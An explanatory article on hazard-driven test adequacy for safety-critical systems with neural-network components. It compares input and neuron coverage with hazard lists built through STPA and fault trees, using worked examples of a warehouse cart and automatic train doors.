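# Testing AI systems against a list of hazards instead of covering their inputs

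## What makes a set of tests sufficient, and why is covering the inputs so hard for AI?

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Hardly any program is small enough to test on every input, so testers need a reason to stop. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient. Most criteria measure how much the tests cover of either the input space (all the inputs a system could receive) or the program's internal parts. Hazard-driven testing instead uses a written list of the dangerous states that the system could get into. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes finding hazards, and a safeguard for each, as ordinary practice in the design of safety-critical systems. The newer proposal is to use the list to decide when testing may stop as well, and much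 of its appeal is that the older criteria are poorly suited to systems that learn their behaviour from data.

### Stopping rule and measurement

*Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) defines a test adequacy criterion as a set of rules for determining whether testers have done enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) traces the question of what counts as enough to the mid-1970s, when the computer scientists Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a stronger criterion, under which a program that passed adequate tests would contain no errors. Researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets their conditions, so every criterion used since then is an approximation.

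Zhu and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "criterion". As a stopping rule, a criterion is a function C(p, s, t) that takes a program p, a specification s and a test set t, and returns true or false. As a measurement, the function returns a number between 0 and 1, the degree of adequacy. A measurement becomes a stopping rule once somebody picks a threshold r, which the mathematics doesn't determine, and agrees to stop when C(p, s, t) ≥ r.

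Sources also disagree somewhat about whether the tests have to pass. Zhu and colleagues judge adequacy by what the tests exercise, not by whether the outputs were right. Pezzè and Young (2007) treat a criterion as a set of obligations, which is satisfied only if at least one test meets each obligation and all the tests succeed. The hazard-driven criterion, like Pezzè and Young's, requires the tests to pass, because a test that exercises a hazard and ends in a crash is not a good reason to stop testing.

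### Coverage on a small program

A warehouse cart, for example, might run a short program that decides whether to brake or drive on. The program's inputs are the distance to the nearest obstacle, in whole centimetres from 0 to 999, whether the load is heavy, and whether the floor is wet.

```
margin = 100
if heavy: margin = margin + 100
if wet:   margin = margin + 100
if distance < margin: brake
else: go
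```

A light cart on a dry floor needs 100 cm to stop. A heavy load doubles that distance, as does a wet floor, so a heavy cart on a wet floor needs 400 cm. The programmer added the two effects instead of multiplying them, so the program allows only 300 cm. For 100 of the 4,000 possible inputs, the cart drives on when it should brake.

Input partitioning divides the input space into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and takes one test from each. A tester might call distances under 100 cm close, 100 to 399 cm medium, and the rest far. Combined with load and floor, these make twelve classes. Combinatorial coverage needs fewer tests because it requires only that certain combinations of values occur somewhere in the tests. If every pair of values must occur, six tests are enough, but they can easily leave out the heavy cart on a wet floor at a medium distance. Even running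 all twelve can miss the fault. A tester who picks 250 cm for the heavy, wet, medium-distance class sees the cart brake, as it should, because the fault appears only from 300 cm upwards.

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal parts that the tests activate. Two tests, a heavy cart on a wet floor at 50 cm and a light cart on a dry floor at 900 cm, together execute every statement and take every branch both ways. Full path coverage requires one test for each route through the program, eight in total, and all eight can pass with the fault still in place.

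Even so, this example is easy to test. Anyone who reads the specification would think to try 399 cm, and a computer could run all 4,000 inputs almost instantly.

### What changes when the system learns

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the distance sensor with a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Even a tiny greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^4096 values, or about 10^9864, which is far too many to test. Partitioning is also unreliable, because it assumes that the members of a class succeed or fail together. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) points out that adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a network err, break this assumption. Two images that look identical to a person can lead the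 network to different decisions.

A learned component also lacks a complete specification, the s in C(p, s, t). According to the National Academies, its training examples are the specification, and they are always incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that the network behaves smoothly between the examples. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) ask what engineers should verify such a system against.

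Many of these systems also work in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even under the conditions the designers planned for. Engineers can hold back some unusual inputs and test on those, but they cannot check before deployment whether the unusual inputs they know about resemble those the system will encounter.

Structural coverage fails because a few inputs can execute all of a neural network's code without testing much of what it has learned. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, which did jobs ranging from recognising digits to detecting malware. In all fifteen cases, the ten inputs executed every line of the code. The lines mostly multiply and add, and the same ones run whether a camera points at a pedestrian or a shadow, because what the network has learned is stored in its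 numerical weights.

### Neuron coverage and its critics

Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage. A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. With outputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network, so testers could still aim for higher coverage.

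Their tool searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and also made several networks trained for the same job disagree. The researchers treated disagreement as the sign of an error, so they didn't have to label images by hand. The search found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network correctly steered left on a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

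In one run from 2,000 starting images, adding the coverage goal raised neuron coverage from 69.4% to 70.6% and made the resulting inputs more varied, but the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues count this as a gain because a search without the goal tends to find many versions of the same mistake. That is reasonable, but it also means the search for disagreement could find plenty of errors without the coverage goal.

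Later work added to the doubt about structural coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by the adversarial search that accompanied it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared a more elaborate structural measure with the share of adversarial images in each of 200 test sets of 1,000 images. The rank correlation was −0.54, whereas a useful measure should have produced a clearly positive one.

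Adversarial images are an odd stand-in for the faults that matter in ordinary use, so the study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, which used natural images, carries more weight. They counted each cluster of similar mistakes as one fault to avoid counting the same error repeatedly. Over four datasets and five networks, they found no correlation between coverage and faults, but the geometric diversity of the inputs correlated positively with the number of faults. To compute this diversity, they described each image by a vector of visual features, stacked the vectors into a matrix V, and took the determinant of V·Vᵀ. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span, which is close to zero for near-duplicates and grows as the images become more varied. Computing it requires no access to the network under test.

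Some evidence suggests that parts of a network's internal structure do bear on failure. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a significant positive correlation, in every model tried, between coverage of "critical pathways" through the network and the rate of failed tests. But the pathways are part of a method for locating faults, and a tester must first work out which ones are critical, so the result offers little support for measuring coverage by counting neurons.

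The most recent criticism concerns when to stop testing. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a leading criterion from 2023 that measures how widely the outputs of neurons spread and vary together. Extra tests can lower its score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The criterion's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 100 if the ±10 pair comes first and 62.5 if the ±5 pair does. In experiments, reordering alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to say that they have covered 80% or to decide when to stop. Researchers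 could still use it to compare test sets or guide a search for new inputs, if someone fixes the problem of falling scores.

### Miles and scenarios

Testers can also sample from a system's use without examining its internals. If test drives resemble ordinary driving, the failures on them give an estimate of the failure rate on the road. But serious failures are rare, so a precise estimate takes a great deal of driving. Suppose human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, and an automated vehicle does about as well. Chance variation in a count of N rare events is about √N, so estimating the vehicle's rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes roughly (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 fatal crashes, or 9.6 billion kilometres of driving. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, also put the requirement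 on the order of billions of kilometres and call large-scale road testing impractical for that reason. Strictly speaking, testers would have to restart the count for each new version of the software.

Developers therefore turn to scenarios, short episodes of traffic such as another car cutting in. They want the scenarios to cover the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions for which they designed it. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, put numbers on this. Their first metric takes a set of scenario categories C and a set of tags L, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and counts the recorded scenarios N(L, C) for every pairing of a tag with a category:

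Coverage(n) = (1 / (n·|L|·|C|)) · Σ Σ min(n, N(L, C))

The sums run over all tags and all categories. At most n examples of each pairing count, so a thousand examples of one pairing cannot make up for the absence of another. Three other metrics measure how much of the recordings the scenarios cover: the share of moments that fall inside some scenario, the share of nearby vehicles that play a part in one, and a combination of the two.

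The researchers tried the metrics on more than 40,000 km of driving that drones had filmed on German motorways, using ten categories and eighteen tags. The rarest pairing occurred 12 times, so coverage at n = 10 was 100%. But only about 75% of the moments fell inside any of the ten categories. In the rest, either there was no other vehicle around or none fitted the descriptions. Adding one category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would raise the 75% to 100%.

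That last step shows how much the score depends on the categories. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two generic categories, driving on a motorway and driving off it, would also cover every moment while missing important information. They leave for future research how well the design domain matches the conditions a vehicle actually meets. The metrics describe the collection of scenarios and don't measure how the vehicle performs in them. Sahu and Carlan, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, see no indication yet of how measures of data quality such as scenario coverage help to detect or reduce problems in learned components.

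### What input coverage does well

A criterion that is a poor guide to when to stop testing can still help testers choose the next test. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* says that, in practice, testers of ordinary code use unmet test obligations less to decide whether they are done than to choose what to try next. The uncovered quarter of the motorway recordings likewise led the researchers to a category they had left out.

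Broad searches also find failures that nobody thought to look for, whereas a list of hazards covers only the dangers that someone foresaw. When researchers found that the driving network turned into the guardrail, they did not have to suspect beforehand that a slightly darker picture of that bend would be dangerous. Testers who no longer use input coverage to decide when to stop testing still have good reason to use it to find failures.

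### Starting from the losses

Safety engineering starts instead from what must not happen. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as the cart injuring a worker. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. For example, the cart is in a hazardous state when it is moving towards an obstacle that is closer than its stopping distance. If the obstacle is a pallet, the collision may only scratch some paint, but in the worst case the obstacle is a person. A mitigation is a design feature or procedure that prevents a hazard or stops it from becoming a loss. A speed limit on wet floors would be a mitigation, as would a bumper switch that cuts the motor on first contact.

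Measuring tests against required behaviour instead of code has some precedent. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) proposes criteria based on properties a program must have, although its measure also considers the inputs. For example, a sorting program must return the same result however the list is shuffled beforehand. A hazard list can serve a similar purpose for a learned component with no written specification. It specifies only the states the whole system must avoid, not the right output for each image.

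Under hazard-driven adequacy, engineers first list the hazards. They use a method such as STPA, in which they examine how each control action in a system could be unsafe, or fault trees, in which they trace an unwanted event back to combinations of failures. They may stop testing when the tests have exercised every item on the list and shown that its mitigation works, even if the tests cover little of the input space or the program's structure.

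For the cart, this leads the tester to try a heavy load, a wet floor and an obstacle just inside 400 cm. The program fails under these conditions, and all the coverage tests above could miss the failure. A downhill ramp between two aisles would also lengthen the stopping distance, but the criterion does not require a test on one if nobody put ramps on the list.

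## How do STPA and fault trees produce a list of things to test?

Testing against a hazard list depends heavily on how engineers write the list. One established method is the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for a missile system. A more recent method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), builds on an accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT published in 2002. In that model, accidents come from inadequate control of a system, and a broken part is only one possible cause.

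*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and identify the loss scenarios. The example here, automatic train doors, is a simplified version of one that Thomas worked through in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012).

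### Losses and hazards

The stakeholders begin by naming the losses. These can be deaths and injuries, but also damage to property, a leak of sensitive data or a ruined reputation. For the doors, Thomas considers a person falling out of the train, a closing door hitting someone, and passengers being unable to get out in an emergency. Leaving emergencies aside keeps the example small, and two hazards remain:

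- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors are open while the train is moving or is not aligned with a platform.

The analysts also have to draw a system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear power plant can't control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can influence whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

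A hazard should also describe the whole system. "Door sensor fails" would be a poor entry because it is only one cause of H-1, and starting from it makes the other causes easy to miss. The handbook advises merging some hazards if the list grows beyond seven to ten, since reviewers find it harder to notice what is missing from a long list.

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint on the system. If the hazard is that a train's doors close on a person, the constraint is that they must not. Constraints can also cover what happens if the hazard occurs anyway, such as requiring the train to detect the trapped person and release them.

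### The control structure

Next, the analysts model the control structure in a diagram that shows who or what controls each process, with which actions and which feedback. The door controller, a small computer, sends open and close commands to the door motors. It receives the position of the doors, a signal from a light beam across the doorway, and the train's speed and position. A fuller model would put a driver above the controller and the railway company above the driver. A line in the diagram shows that a command or signal can travel that way, but the analysts don't assume that the motors obey or that the signals are correct.

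The controller also needs an internal record of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. Thomas picks the variables for this record out of the hazards. H-1 mentions the doorway, H-2 mentions movement and alignment, and both mention the doors. That makes four variables with two values each:

- doors open or closed
- train aligned with a platform or not
- train stopped or moving
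- person in the doorway or not

A context is one combination of values, so four two-valued variables give 2⁴ = 16 contexts. A fifth variable for emergencies would bring the number to 32. If the analysts overlook a variable, the contexts it would have added are missing from the list.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a given context. There are four ways for this to happen. The controller can fail to give a command, give it when it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The last of these applies only to commands that go on for a while. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but that claim covers only the types, and the analysts still have to find the contexts. Part of the table for the doors, adapted from Thomas, looks like this:

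| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | After the doors have closed on a person (H-1) | While the train is moving, or has stopped away from a platform (H-2) | Before the train has stopped (H-2) | Not hazardous at a normal stop |
| Close | Before the train moves off (H-2) | While a person is in the doorway (H-1) | Before passengers have finished boarding (H-1), or after the train has started moving (H-2) | Before the doors have fully closed (H-2) |

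Thomas marks doors that never open at a platform as not hazardous, because this annoys passengers but leads to none of the listed hazards. A railway that regards it as a loss has to add a hazard to the list.

Thomas also shows how to generate the candidates mechanically. He writes each one as (S, T, CA, C), where S is the controller, T is the type (provided or not provided), CA is the control action and C is the context. One controller, two types, two commands and 16 contexts give 64 candidates, not counting variations in timing. The engineers then remove the harmless ones, which takes knowledge of trains as well as logic. Among the candidates where the open command is provided, they would keep the eight in which the train is moving and the four in which it has stopped away from a platform. Those twelve reduce to the two conditions in the table.

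Inverting the entry "the door controller gives the close command while a person is in the doorway" produces a safety requirement: the door controller must not give the close command while a person is in the doorway. The context has to be the real state of the doorway. "While the controller has wrongly recorded the doorway as clear" would be wrong because it describes a cause, and causes belong to the fourth step.

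Safety requirements can contradict each other, and Thomas gives a check for this. Let R(S, CA, C) be true if controller S must give command CA in context C. Let HP be true if giving the command leads to hazard H, and HNP if not giving it does. Then R has to satisfy two conditions:

HP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬R(S, CA, C)

HNP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ R(S, CA, C)

If giving a command and withholding it both lead to a hazard in the same context, no R can satisfy both conditions. This happens with the close command in three of the four contexts where the doors are open and a person is in the doorway. In those three, the train is moving or away from a platform, so closing the doors leads to H-1 and leaving them open leads to H-2. A computer can flag the conflict, but engineers have to resolve it, and the solution may lie outside the door controller. An interlock that stops the train from moving while a door is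 open would prevent two of the three contexts. The interlock is then a mitigation that testers need to check.

### Loss scenarios

The requirement gives testers something to check, but they also need to know how the controller might come to break it. A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. To find one, the analysts work backwards from an entry in the table. The controller may have broken down, its program may be wrong, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its process model may not match reality. Thomas traces the close command to a process model in which the doorway is clear when really it isn't. Here are two ways that could happen:

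1. The receiver for the light beam has failed and reports an unbroken beam whatever is in the way. A passenger is standing in the doorway, but the controller records it as clear and gives the close command.
2. The controller checks the beam, sounds a two-second warning chime, and gives the close command without checking again. A late passenger steps in during the chime. The beam, the chime and the controller all work exactly as their designers intended.

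Testers can turn each scenario into a test. They can force the beam's signal to "clear" and put a dummy in the doorway, or they can move the dummy in one second after the chime starts. The obvious test of the requirement, with the dummy standing in the doorway from the beginning, wouldn't reveal the problem with the chime because the doors would pass.

Hazards can also arise without an unsafe control action. For example, a faulty motor may close the doors even though the controller never gave the close command.

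Leveson and Thomas warn against listing bare causes such as "sensor failure", because a bare list hides how several causes can combine. But analysts can't easily tell when STPA's fourth step is finished. For example, Leveson and Thomas's list of reasons why an aircraft's brake controller might not register a touchdown includes a wet runway, a crosswind and failed sensors, and ends with "etc." *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

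Leveson and Thomas list test plans among the uses for STPA's results, and researchers have automated some of the work. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson, 2015) turns the unsafe combinations of variables into software safety requirements, then builds a model of the controller's safety-related states and generates test cases from it. When there are too many contexts, it uses combinatorial coverage instead, as in the six tests that covered every pair of values for the cart. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) adds a matrix that links each requirement to the test model. Deriving tests this way is still fairly unusual for systems with learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers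 that applied STPA to such systems, and only four derived test cases.

### Replacing the light beam with a camera

Suppose the railway replaces the light beam with a camera and a neural network that detects whether a person is in the doorway. The table of unsafe control actions still has the same 16 contexts, and testers can run the door controller through all of them in seconds. But a controller that handles all 16 correctly can still close the doors on somebody if the network fails to detect them, because the controller is programmed to give the close command when the network's output is "clear."

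Testers could count the real state of the doorway and the network's report separately. Sixteen real contexts with two possible reports each make only 32 combinations. But the combination "person present, report clear" covers every image of a person that the network might get wrong, such as a child in front of a dark bag, a passenger behind an umbrella, or a wheelchair user with low sun shining into the lens. As with the cart's camera, there are far too many possible images to test.

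The analysis still narrows the search. Testers need to check only whether the network misses people in the doorway, not whether it can tell a guard from a passenger. But the analysis provides no rule for choosing which images of people in doorways to test.

Loss scenarios can help a little with that choice. Qi and colleagues note that a network's mistakes can come from its architecture, its training or its data, and that observing the finished system may not reveal the cause. Only two of the 31 papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. DeepSTPA, the extension Qi and colleagues propose, adds control loops for the stages of development, such as preparing the data and training the network, and also models the network's individual layers. For the train doors, such an analysis might treat the team that collects the training images as another controller. One scenario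 could be that the team filmed only in summer, so the network misses people in heavy winter coats. Testers would then know to try images of people in such coats, but only if an analyst had thought of that scenario.

### A fault tree for the same hazard

The Bell engineers used fault trees to find which combinations of component failures could accidentally launch a Minuteman missile. The unwanted event goes at the top of the tree, and logic gates connect it to its causes below. An AND gate means that the event above it occurs only if all the events below it occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

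Suppose the train doors also have an edge sensor, a pressure strip that reverses the door when it touches something. The unwanted event is that the door closes on a person, and a light touch followed by a reversal doesn't count. The tree is then very small:

```
          Door closes on a person
                    |
                   AND
            ________|________
           |                 |
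    Camera misses       Door-edge
     the person        sensor fails
```

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event means the rest are no longer enough. This tree has one minimal cut set, in which the camera misses the person and the door-edge sensor fails.

Trees with OR gates usually have more. In an example that Thomas takes from the original Bell study, a hot-water tank ruptures if its relief valve fails to lift (A) and one of three other things goes wrong. The temperature device may fail to trigger the controller (B), the controller may fail to operate the gas valve (C), or the gas valve may fail to close (D). In Boolean algebra, with multiplication for AND and addition for OR, the rupture is

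T = A·(B + C + D) = A·B + A·C + A·D

so there are three minimal cut sets. A, C and D together would also burst the tank, but that set isn't minimal because A and C are enough. The relief valve appears in all three minimal cut sets, which is a good reason to look at it first.

Testers can get test cases from a minimal cut set by causing all but one of its events and checking that the remaining safeguard holds. For the doors, they would force the network to report a clear doorway and check that the edge sensor reverses the door. Then they would disconnect the edge sensor and check that the camera keeps the door open for people. This second test again raises the problem of choosing images. They would learn little from causing both failures at once, because this design has nothing else to stop the door.

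Engineers who know how often each basic event occurs can also calculate a probability. If the camera misses one person in 1,000, the edge sensor fails in one closing in 10,000, and the two are independent, then the door closes on one in 10 million people in its way. But the independence assumption is often wrong. Thomas gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had originally believed that its primary and backup O-rings were independent, but low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both, and they failed together in the 1986 accident. On a train, frost might blur the camera and stiffen the edge sensor at the same time.

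Adding the edge sensor doesn't remove any entries from the STPA table. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard may not work.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

The fault tree above doesn't account for the late passenger who steps in during the chime. Suppose the designers switched the edge sensor off for the last two centimetres of travel so that the door wouldn't reopen when it met its own rubber seal. A passenger who reaches in during the chime could then get their fingers caught without either event in the minimal cut set happening. The camera was right when the controller last checked it, and the edge sensor was off by design.

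Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a real case of this kind. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered a landing. The sensors were also expected to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements left this out. The software engineers had the program start running early to even out the load on the processor. Although each part did what its designers had asked of it, the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

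Someone could add "doorway reading out of date" to the fault tree for the doors so that it covers the late passenger. Thomas complains that the method gives little guidance on finding such events, so analysts rely on experience. He cites a tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system that left out the case where the system displays an alert and the air traffic controller doesn't notice it. He also objects that many trees reduce software to a single box labelled "software failure", which is of little use to the people who have to make the software safe.

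"Camera misses the person" has much the same problem, because one box stands for an enormous variety of images. It also isn't clear that a miss is a failure in the usual sense of a component departing from its specification, because the specification might allow the network to miss one person in 1,000.

STPA, by contrast, has analysts consider feedback, timing and flawed requirements at each point in the control loop. Leveson and Thomas, who are not neutral about STPA, say that every comparison found it caught all the causes that older methods caught and many more.

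### What goes in and what comes out

Both methods depend on things that the analysts have to supply:

| | STPA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Losses, system boundary, model of the control structure | The unwanted event, a model of the system, failure rates if engineers want a probability |
| Result | Hazards, unsafe control actions, safety requirements, loss scenarios | Combinations of failures, minimal cut sets, sometimes a probability |

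The model behind a fault tree is often only the analyst's mental picture of the system, which makes it hard to check that two analysts working on the same tree have the same system in mind. There is also no rule for when to stop breaking events down into smaller ones. Thomas observes that people tend to stop when the causes are no longer obvious, although the less obvious causes are often the most important. In STPA, analysts at least write down the control structure, so a reviewer can see when a controller lacks the feedback it needs.

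An STPA hazard such as H-1 can also serve as the unwanted event at the top of a fault tree. One paper in the survey by Qi and colleagues combined the two methods for teams of mobile robots.

If the analysts find an important unsafe control action that leads to none of their hazards, Leveson and Thomas say a hazard may be missing, and the analysts go back to the first step. The analysts also record which unsafe control action each loss scenario explains, which hazard that action leads to, and which loss could follow. When a test with a late passenger fails, engineers can therefore trace the chime to the close command, the close command to H-1, and H-1 to an injured passenger.

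## When does a hazard count as exercised and mitigated?

If a train door closes on a test dummy, the mitigation has clearly failed, but testers have to find out why a dummy came out unharmed, because the dangerous situation may never have come up. The criterion therefore needs exact definitions of "exercised" and "mitigated".

Let L be the hazard list and T the set of tests. Coverage is the number of listed items that the tests have both exercised and shown to be mitigated, divided by the number of items on the list:

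Coverage(L, T) = |{i ∈ L : E(i, T) and M(i, T)}| / |L|

E(i, T) is true if at least one test in T brings about the condition that item i describes. M(i, T) is true if the mitigation acts and prevents the loss in at least one of those tests, and none of them ends in the loss. Suppose a list has 20 items. If the tests exercise 19 of them but show a working mitigation for only 17, coverage is 17/20, or 85%.

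Hazard-driven adequacy requires 100% coverage of the listed hazards. A lower threshold would make little sense because every hazard counts equally, so at 95% the one uncovered hazard out of 20 could be the deadliest. The score also depends on the length of the list, so a team that has covered 18 of 20 hazards could reach 100% by deleting the other two, without making the train any safer.

The condition in E(i, T) is whatever would lead to the loss if the mitigation weren't there. Some mitigations prevent the hazard, so it doesn't occur in a successful test. For example, the door controller should keep the doors open when someone is standing in the doorway. To exercise H-1 (the doors close on a person), testers have to put a dummy in the doorway when the doors are due to close, but the doors don't have to close on it. The edge sensor acts later, so to exercise it, the door has to reach the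 dummy.

### Four ways a test can end

Suppose testers want to know whether the edge sensor works. They put a dummy in the doorway, force the camera's network to report a clear doorway, and let the controller close the doors. The test can end in four ways:

| Result | Example | Does the item count? |
|---|---|---|
| Not exercised | The forced report never reaches the controller, which sees the dummy and keeps the doors open | No |
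| Failed | The door closes on the dummy | No |
| Lucky escape | The dummy topples onto the platform before the door reaches it | No |
| Mitigated | The edge sensor touches the dummy and the door reverses | Yes |

The dummy is unharmed in three of the four cases, so a tester who only checks the dummy would record three passes. To tell those three cases apart, testers need a log of the report that reached the controller, the close command, the signal from the edge sensor and the movement of the door. The timing also matters, because the test has failed if the sensor reverses the door only after the door has crushed the dummy's fingers.

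Many safeguards do nothing visible until something goes wrong, so it is easy to mistake luck for a working safeguard. *fail safe mechanisms must be tested* (2014) gives the example of a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when its program stops responding. If nobody switched the timer on, the computer may behave exactly as it would with a working timer until the program hangs. Engineers therefore can't count the timer as a mitigation unless they have tested it against each fault that matters or, if there are too many faults, can argue that their tests cover enough of them.

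Testers can rule out a lucky escape by repeating the test with the safeguard switched off. If the door closes on the dummy when the edge sensor is disconnected and reverses when it is connected, the sensor made the difference. If the door doesn't close on the dummy either time, something else protected it and the item doesn't count yet. When a repeat would be too dangerous or expensive, testers can run it in a simulator.

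The same test can also count for one item and not for another. If the camera sees the dummy, the controller keeps the doors open. That is a success for the camera but doesn't exercise the edge sensor. A train with an excellent camera could run for years without anyone finding out that its edge sensor had failed.

### Hazards, commands and causes

The formula works for any kind of item, but the score depends on how finely the list divides the danger. The analysis of the train doors offers five kinds of item:

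| Kind of item | Example | What full coverage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The doors close on a person | Other commands that lead to the same hazard |
| Unsafe control action | The controller gives the close command while a person is in the doorway | Different causes of the same command |
| Safety requirement | The controller must not give the close command while a person is in the doorway | Different ways of breaking the requirement |
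| Loss scenario | A late passenger steps in during the warning chime | Variations, such as a child or a walking stick |
| Minimal cut set | The camera misses the person and the edge sensor fails | Accidents in which nothing fails |

Counting by hazard takes very few tests. Testers stand a dummy in the doorway and check that the controller does not send the close command. Then they request the open command while the train is moving and check that the controller does not send it. If the controller passes both tests, both hazards count as exercised and mitigated, so coverage is 2/2, or 100%.

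The table of unsafe control actions has nine entries, if opening the doors on a moving train and opening them away from a platform count separately. Three lead to H-1 and six to H-2. The two tests cover one entry each, so coverage by unsafe control action is 2/9, or about 22%. Neither test checks, for example, that the doors open again after closing on someone.

Even if seven more tests bring this to 9/9, the late passenger can still get hurt. In the test for the entry about a person in the doorway, the dummy stands there from the start. For the entry about closing before passengers have finished boarding, testers might only check that the doors stay open for a minimum time. Neither test includes someone stepping in during the chime. The analysts wrote down two loss scenarios for the close command, one with the late passenger and one with a sensor that wrongly reports a clear doorway. Coverage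 of those scenarios is 0/2.

Safety requirements are about as fine-grained as unsafe control actions, since engineers write each requirement by inverting an unsafe control action. Engineers can make the requirements finer by writing one for each context. The open command, for example, is unsafe in twelve contexts, so it would have twelve requirements instead of two. But the added detail only covers when the controller must withhold the command. It doesn't cover the reasons the controller might fail to do so, and the chime belongs among those reasons.

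Covering every loss scenario also covers every unsafe control action only if each action has at least one scenario on the list. If the analysts ran out of time and wrote none for "close command stopped too soon", testers could cover every scenario without testing that action.

Hazard-driven adequacy doesn't require choosing a single level, because the hazard list includes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios as well as hazards, and every item has to count. It makes sense to add that a hazard counts only when everything listed beneath it does. H-1 would then stay uncovered until the door passes the test with the late passenger, and a team couldn't report 100% after passing only two easy tests.

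### Counting safety requirements on a robot car

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner built a tool that measures coverage by safety requirement. Engineers draw the controller's behaviour as a diagram of states and transitions, using the STPA requirements as conditions on the transitions. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, then checks that the diagram obeys the requirements. The tool then takes random walks through the diagram and saves each route as a test.

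The tool tracks three scores: the share of states visited, the share of transitions taken, and the share of STPA requirements that appear in at least one test. The user chooses one, and the tool stops generating tests when that score reaches 100% or after a set number of steps.

To decide which requirement a test belongs to, the tool compares words. It splits the requirement and the description of a transition into words and symbols, and calculates

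similarity = (number of matching words / number of words in the longer text) × 100

If the similarity is above a threshold, the tool links the requirement to the transition, and any test that takes the transition covers the requirement. The user can set the threshold from 5% to 100%. A low threshold can link barely related texts. Even a high one can link conditions with opposite meanings, because two ten-word conditions that differ only in "true" and "false" are 90% similar.

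Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tried the method on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front, using two Lego robots as the cars. The controller had three commands (accelerate, decelerate and stop fully) and three variables with five values each, which makes 125 contexts per command. They reduced the 125 to 25 by requiring only that every pair of values occur in at least one context. The analysis produced 32 unsafe scenarios, 18 for acceleration and seven for each of the other commands, and the tool turned these into 32 requirements. The test model had seven states and 32 transitions.

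The study used requirement coverage as the stopping rule and ran the tool with three search methods. A depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another, while a breadth-first search tries all the next steps before going further.

| Search | Tests | States visited | Transitions taken | Requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 119 | 85.7% | 71.9% | 32 of 32 |
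| Breadth-first | 24 | 85.7% | 53.1% | 32 of 32 |
| Both | 249 | 100% | 87.5% | 32 of 32 |

(The paper gives the 87.5% as 18 of 32 transitions, but 18 of 32 would be 56.3%. It is probably a misprint for 28.)

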